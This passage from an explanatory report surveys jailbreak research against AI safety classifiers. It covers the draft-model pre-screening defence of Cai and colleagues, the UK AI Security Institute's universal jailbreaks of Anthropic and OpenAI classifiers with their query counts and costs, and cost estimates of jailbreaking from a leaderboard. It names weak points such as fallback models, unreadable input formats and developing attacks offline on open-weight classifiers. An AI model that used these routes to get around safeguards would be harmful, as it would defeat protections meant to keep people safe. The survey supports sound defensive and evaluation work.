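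Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some harmless requests as a safety margin, so a jailbreak may get through this margin without reaching anything dangerous. Within about two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also raises more false alarms in routine coding. Any test of the technique run before July is now out of date, although the underlying model may be the same.

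When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead, which keeps the product useful after a false alarm. But Opus 4.8 was the most vulnerable of Franco's three models on cybersecurity, so a disguised request that fails on Fable 5 could still succeed on Opus 4.8 unless other safeguards catch it.

### Small models as an early warning

Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, propose using the transfer of jailbreaks between models for defence. A guard that reads only the prompt is fast but misses many attacks, while one that also reads the answer catches more but must wait for the large model to write it. In their design, a very small model drafts several answers, and an existing guard reads these before the large model starts. If a jailbreak for the large model also works on the small one, some of the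 drafts will be harmful.

With b drafts, and with ℓᵢ equal to 1 if the guard flags draft i and 0 otherwise, the system blocks the prompt when

(ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_b) / b > τ.

The main tests used 20 drafts and a threshold τ of 0.15, so four flagged drafts were enough to block a prompt. The method can block a jailbreak that works on the small model only some of the time, as long as it works more often than a harmless prompt produces a flagged draft.

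Cai and colleagues used 50 harmful requests to develop attacks on three open-weight models, Llama-3-70B, Qwen1.5-72B and Phi-3-medium. The draft models had only 125 and 135 million parameters. With the better draft model, the design missed 32.4% fewer attacks on average than a guard that read only the prompt, and 17.4% fewer than one that read the large model's answer. Compared with the prompt-only guard, it missed 57% fewer attacks that used GCG suffixes, but under 8% fewer that used AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts. Much of this difference arose because GCG prompts transferred to the draft models far more often than AutoDAN prompts did.

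Screening took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds per detected attack, while the guard that waited for the full answer took from 8.8 seconds to more than five minutes, depending on the model. The draft system accepted 98% of harmless prompts, the same as the guards it was compared with, but a 2% false-positive rate would be far too high for a large commercial service. The harmless prompts were also general writing and reasoning tasks, an easier test than, for example, a nurse's question about a dangerous dose would be.

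The draft models may not be detecting transferred jailbreaks at all. One of them, OPT-125M, is a base model with no safety training to defeat, so it may write something harmful simply because the prompt is about something harmful. Sending it the same requests without a jailbreak would show how much the attack contributes.

Structured input could be a particular problem for this defence. GPT-3.5 Turbo was largely protected from Base64 jailbreaks because it could not read them, and a model with 125 million parameters can read far fewer formats than GPT-3.5. If the small model can't understand a request written as a database query, its drafts may be harmless nonsense while the large model understands the request and answers it. The researchers did not test such formats. They argue that the models' different vocabularies would hinder an attacker who tried to fool both, but they did not test such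 an attack.

### Universal jailbreaks found by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading companies' safeguards by attacking them, often before a model's release. UKTN (2025), citing AISI's December 2025 review, reported that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable.

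In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks of two closed systems. The paper reports scores for the technical detail in answers to biological misuse questions that were not used during development.

| System attacked | Average score | Best of 50 answers per question | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | 25.5% | 39.9% | 660,000 | $330 |
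| The same, with basic prompting added | 68% | 80.4% | – | – |
| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 | 75.6% | 94.3% | 800,000 | $210 |

Earlier, people had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Constitutional Classifiers and found only one fully successful attack. Both companies confirmed that they knew of no earlier automated attack succeeding in the same setting.

The low prices leave out most of the effort. AISI spent months on the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. The companies had also agreed not to ban the accounts used in the tests. An ordinary account that triggered so many blocks would probably lose access. Both companies have since added defences against the method. As of late November 2026, AISI's red-team posts included no newer jailbreak finding.

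AISI notes that the models' own refusals were much easier to get past than the classifiers. A jailbreak developed on an open-weight model has usually overcome only such refusals, which are the weaker part of a system like Anthropic's.

AISI's experts also broke OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards in 2026. The Decoder reported that they took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, says that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's release, some within hours. OpenAI reports that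 it fixed the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be jailbroken for far less. The GPT-5.6 result is compatible with AISI's, because AISI attacked versions from before the release and OpenAI fixed the problems AISI reported. AISI's specialists may also find in hours jailbreaks that a standard set of attacks misses.

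AISI recommends that providers look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, because an attacker has unlimited chances to learn from a classifier that judges each exchange separately. Hundreds of thousands of queries from one group of accounts are easy to notice. An attacker could avoid sending that many by first developing the attack on an open-weight classifier, but only if the attack also worked on the provider's classifier.
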